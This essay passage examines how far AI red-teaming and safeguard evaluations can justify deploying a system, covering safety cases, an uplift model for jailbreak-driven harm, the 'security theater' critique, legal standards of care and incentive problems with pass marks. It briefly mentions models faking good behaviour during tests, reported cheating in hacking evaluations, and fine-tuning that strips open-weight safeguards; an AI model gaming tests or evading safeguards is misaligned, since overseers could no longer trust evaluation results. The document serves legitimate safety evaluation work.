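Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, judges the strength of a clean test result by how far it should change someone's beliefs. Suppose an assistant either resists every malicious email or sends money in response to 1% of them. A clean test of 1,000 emails is about 23,000 times as likely from the secure assistant as from the weak one. If the weak assistant sends money in response to only 0.01%, the clean test is 1.1 times as likely from the secure one, so the buyer learns almost nothing. Kaur concludes that a clean benchmark can be very strong evidence against common failures,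 even stronger than one reproduced failure is as evidence of weakness. No benchmark of feasible size is strong evidence of safety when the failures are rare enough.

A safety case sets out why the test results justify using the system. The UK Ministry of Defence defines one as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which quotes this definition, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't do something dangerous, and a control case is an argument that safeguards prevent people from using it to do so.

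### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for developers of the most advanced models. The accounts company could follow them too:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. For example, a fraud gang with only an email address must not be able to redirect a payment.
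2. Describe the safeguards. Some limit what people can get from the system, such as the mail filter. Others limit who can reach it, such as supplier registration, or keep the safeguards effective, such as regular updates to the filter.
3. Collect evidence from red teams, static tests and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of it or assess what the developer gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new attacks.
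5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim in step 1. Outsiders should review the reasoning, and the developer could publish a redacted version.

A static test is acceptable evidence under this guidance only as part of a wider case. The steps do not specify how much evidence is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses that question with a worked example of what developers should measure and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk.

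### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that the model, with its safeguards, adds less than a threshold *T* to the harm expected each year.

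Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). For each tester, this produces a curve relating hours spent to requests fulfilled.

Some safeguards, such as account bans, need a separate test. If the system kept banning testers, they would spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, a tester who would have been banned therefore gets a notice and a time penalty. Another team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, which determines the length of the penalty.

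The developer then uses what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model to convert the curves into harm. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from one success, *f*(*t*) describes how long novices keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting *t* days succeeds. The developer calculates *R* with no AI assistant and again with the guarded one. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

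Safeguards reduce harm by slowing people down. If a novice can use *Q* answers a day, *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days from an unguarded model. Evading the safeguards for those answers takes another *E*(*r*) days, which the red team estimates. The novice therefore needs the extra days to get equally far:

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten novices try each year, each gives up after 100 days, and each success causes €100 million in damage. Without AI, 1% succeed, so the expected harm is €10 million a year. With an unguarded model, 10% succeed, so it rises to €100 million a year.

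Suppose a novice uses two answers a day, and the red team finds that each answer takes half a day of jailbreaking. In 100 days he gets 100 answers instead of 200, so he gets only as far as he would in 50 days with the unguarded model. If the chance of success at that point is 3%, the expected harm is €30 million, and the guarded assistant has added €20 million of that. With a threshold of €25 million for added harm, the developer could deploy it.

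The developer keeps testing after release because far more people can then look for jailbreaks. If the risk estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so one month was fast enough.

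### The weakest assumption in the safety case

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that experts can estimate the numbers red-teaming doesn't measure, or at least err on the safe side. Red-teaming measures only how long it takes to evade the safeguards. Tests of the model without safeguards help show how much it speeds up an attack. Experts must estimate how many people will attempt one, how long they will persist, how often they would succeed without AI and how much damage they would do. The safety case's only evidence that these estimates are conservative is "expert assessment".

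A small error in an estimate can reverse the decision. With 13 attempts a year instead of 10, the assistant in the example would add €26 million and exceed the threshold. Red-teaming would not reveal this error. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest using pessimistic estimates, but warn that too much pessimism would burden companies with false alarms.

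The safety case also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. This assumption rests partly on 2024 research suggesting that models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Developers would need to check this again for newer models. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking skills. This is a reason not to take test behaviour at face value, although cheating on a task is different from faking good behaviour.

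Even with good estimates, the method suits only slow harms. Clymer and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause harm, and they leave fast-moving threats for later work. A fraud gang needs only one successful email, so a month to respond is far too long for the accounts assistant. The company would do better to base its safety case on the €5,000 daily payment limit, which doesn't require it to estimate how long the gang will keep trying.

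According to the forum essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence on their safeguards against biological misuse, but not a full safety case.

### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) doubted that red-teaming was defined well enough for regulators to rely on. They examined six exercises, covering Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models attacked at DEF CON. Two lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers and members of the public had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the easiest kinds of harm to produce.

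Only three of the six red-teaming exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none had a published total cost. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers proposed repairs, though outsiders often couldn't tell whether they had worked. Feffer and colleagues also point out a conflict of interest, since an internal team may never recommend blocking a release and an external team usually has no power to block one.

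They concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. They still saw value in red-teaming, because in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including which version the team will attack, how much risk is acceptable, who will see the report and who must make the repairs.

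Some of the replies accept much of the criticism. Feffer also co-wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, in which Sinha and colleagues propose borrowing rules of engagement and structured threat modelling from computer security. If that works, the vagueness comes from the field being young and isn't permanent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* puts more weight on repairs, calling the exercise "performative" unless someone tracks the findings, fixes them and verifies that the fixes don't create new problems. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues answers the complaint about purpose, because the developer sets a threshold and knows in advance what a bad result will lead to.

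Spelda and Stritecky are less hopeful, arguing that testing cannot guarantee safety and that companies' safety practices help to calm public unease and support commercial development. They may be right about the companies' motives, but a test that finds a way to steal €19,000 is useful even without a guarantee of safety, whatever the company hoped to gain by running it.

Two years after Feffer and colleagues published, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that researchers still question whether red-teaming gives reliable, reproducible results. The team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome. The charge that red-teaming is theatre is therefore still fair against a company that announces it has red-teamed a product and reveals nothing else, but much weaker against one that publishes its scope, effort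 and failures.

### What testing counts as reasonable care

If a fraudster steals from a customer through the accounts assistant, a court may have to decide whether the vendor tested the assistant carefully enough. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that red-teaming remains the industry's standard of care in the United States, even after President Trump revoked the executive order that endorsed it. If so, a developer's failure to red-team could serve as evidence of negligence.

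"Red-teaming" can mean half an hour or half a year of testing, so a vendor that ran only a short static test could claim to have met the standard.

Common practice may not protect that vendor. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs had radios to receive weather reports, but the court held that careful owners would have installed them. By the same reasoning, a court could require adaptive testing even if most vendors ran only static tests. *Catastrophic Liability* suggests NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a measure of what is reasonable. It argues that the framework calls for documented testing and a plan to halt systems that are too risky, and that many AI companies appear to fall short of it.

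*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions a formula that some scholars use and others dispute. In its usual form, a developer is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose each customer has a 5% chance per year of losing €80,000 to fraud, an expected loss of €4,000. If adding a daily payment limit to the software cost €500, leaving it out would be hard to defend. A single customer wouldn't need to spend €150,000 on a long red-team exercise. But a vendor with 1,000 customers faces a total expected loss of €4 million, and the exercise would be worth its cost if it prevented even 4% of that.

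A vendor might also argue that the attacker's jailbreak was an independent act that broke the chain of responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks. A red team's report could help establish whether a jailbreak was sophisticated, since it is hard to call an attack sophisticated if testers found it in ten minutes.

The records of a red-team test matter as well as the test itself. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* describes a panel at the security conference RSAC 2026, where the lawyer Scott Giordano said red-teaming was "rapidly becoming a legal standard". Another panellist, Kip Boyle, warned that a finding the company chose not to fix could become damaging evidence in a lawsuit. Some of the panellists work in security testing and advice, which gives them some interest in calling red-teaming compulsory,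 and courts may disagree with them.

### Five hard cases

The same exercise can meet one criterion and fail another. The table shows whether the red-teaming would be adequate under each criterion, applied literally and on its own. The testers are assumed to be capable and to have several weeks, except for the model without powers, where the test took one day.

| Case | Effort | Coverage | Strong attacker | Pass mark | Structured argument | Verdict |
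|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts run only a static test, with a clean result | Yes | Yes, if the list is broad | No | Yes | Only for known attacks | Inadequate against attackers who adapt |
| Clean report, but the developer updates the model the next day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for the new version | Adequate for the old version only |
| Testers find many flaws, and the developer repairs them all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not before a re-test | Not before a re-test | A good test of a system that still needs another |
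| Model is easily fooled but has no powers | No | No | Yes, if testers control the model | No | Yes | Adequate if the testers checked the limits |
| Open-weight model with safeguards that users can remove | Yes | Yes | No, unless testers retrain it | Yes | Not if it relies on the safeguards | Inadequate |

Experts who run only a static test don't use the skill that makes them valuable. Their work still supports the modest claim that the assistant resists the attacks in that test.

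An update can weaken a model's safeguards even when it has nothing to do with security. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which further training on harmless examples had this effect. The vendor therefore can't assume that the old test result still holds after training the accounts assistant on a new set of ordinary invoices. GovAI recommends that developers report how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge.

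A long list of repaired flaws is good evidence that the testers were effective but weaker evidence that the system is secure, because other flaws probably remain and a repair may block only the exact email the testers used.

A high attack success rate can be acceptable when the model has little power to act. Suppose an assistant only sorts invoices into folders by date, and a clerk opens every invoice. A tester fools the assistant in an hour and spends the rest of the day confirming that it cannot send mail, read other records or make payments. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they have proper controls. The same rate would be unacceptable if the assistant also wrote summaries, since a false summary might persuade the clerk to pay.

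An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Spelda and Stritecky cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to break a model's safeguards. Clymer and colleagues require the developer to respond within a month, which it cannot do here because it can't recall the copies. Testing the original refusals for weeks therefore reveals little about what a determined user can do. Testers should retrain the model themselves and measure what it can do afterwards.

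Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. AISI tested this on open-weight biological models in October 2026 and found it effective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Another possible argument is that society can withstand the misuse, for example because hospitals have already fixed the software flaws the model could find.

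The verdict is different if the accounts company runs an open-weight model on its own servers. A supplier can't retrain that copy by sending an email. This case supports GovAI's recommendation to judge safeguards separately for each major way of deploying a model.

The structured argument handles these cases best because the vendor has to name the system, the attacker and the harm. It is also the easiest criterion to satisfy with good writing. A vendor can write 50 pages that depend on one optimistic estimate, whereas anyone can see that a test lasted only an afternoon. A buyer should therefore ask for the hours of testing, the attack types, the attacker and the results as well as the argument.

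### What a pass mark does to behaviour

A company that writes down its pass mark before the test can't decide afterwards that four stolen payments were acceptable. But once a sale or a release depends on meeting that mark, the company has a reason to improve the score without improving the system.

The simplest way is to train against the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test emails get a false invoice paid. The vendor trains its filter on all 1,000, runs them again and reports that none succeed. In a fresh set of 1,000, 40 might still succeed. By Kaur's reasoning, a test is evidence only if secure and insecure systems tend to get different results, and after this training both would pass.

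Vendors can't ignore the attacks that testers find, because the purpose of red-teaming is to repair flaws. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer trains on the red team's queries only through the routine patching that also runs in normal use. A vendor could also split the attacks into two sets, using one for repairs and leaving the other with an outside tester for the final score.

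A vendor can also get a favorable report by choosing lenient testers. Even with competent testers, it can choose which report to show. If each team has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, a vendor that hires three teams has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one report that misses it, and can show buyers only that one. Vendors should have to register each exercise before it starts and disclose them all. IAPS wanted outside evaluators to have enough authority over methods and scope, which would also stop a vendor from hiring a good team and forbidding it to use the telephone.

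Clymer and colleagues give testers a reason to try hard. Contractors get a wage, plus a bonus for evading safeguards, and they own no shares in the developer. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others, but a tester who fears for her job may keep using a reliable trick instead of trying something new.

Other criteria can distort behaviour when they become targets. Requiring a set number of hours encourages testers to work slowly, and requiring a list of attacks encourages them to try each one only briefly. GovAI wants developers to report how often their safeguards reject harmless requests, to discourage filters that block too much.

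The pressure can also make people hide flaws. Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier warning that treating red-teaming as an audit may lead people to share less about vulnerabilities. An engineer who knows about a weak payment tool may keep quiet if one more finding would delay the release, and a manager may not want the flaw recorded in writing if a court could later read the record. A company can reduce this risk by letting the red team report its findings freely during development and applying the pass mark only to a separate final test run by other people.
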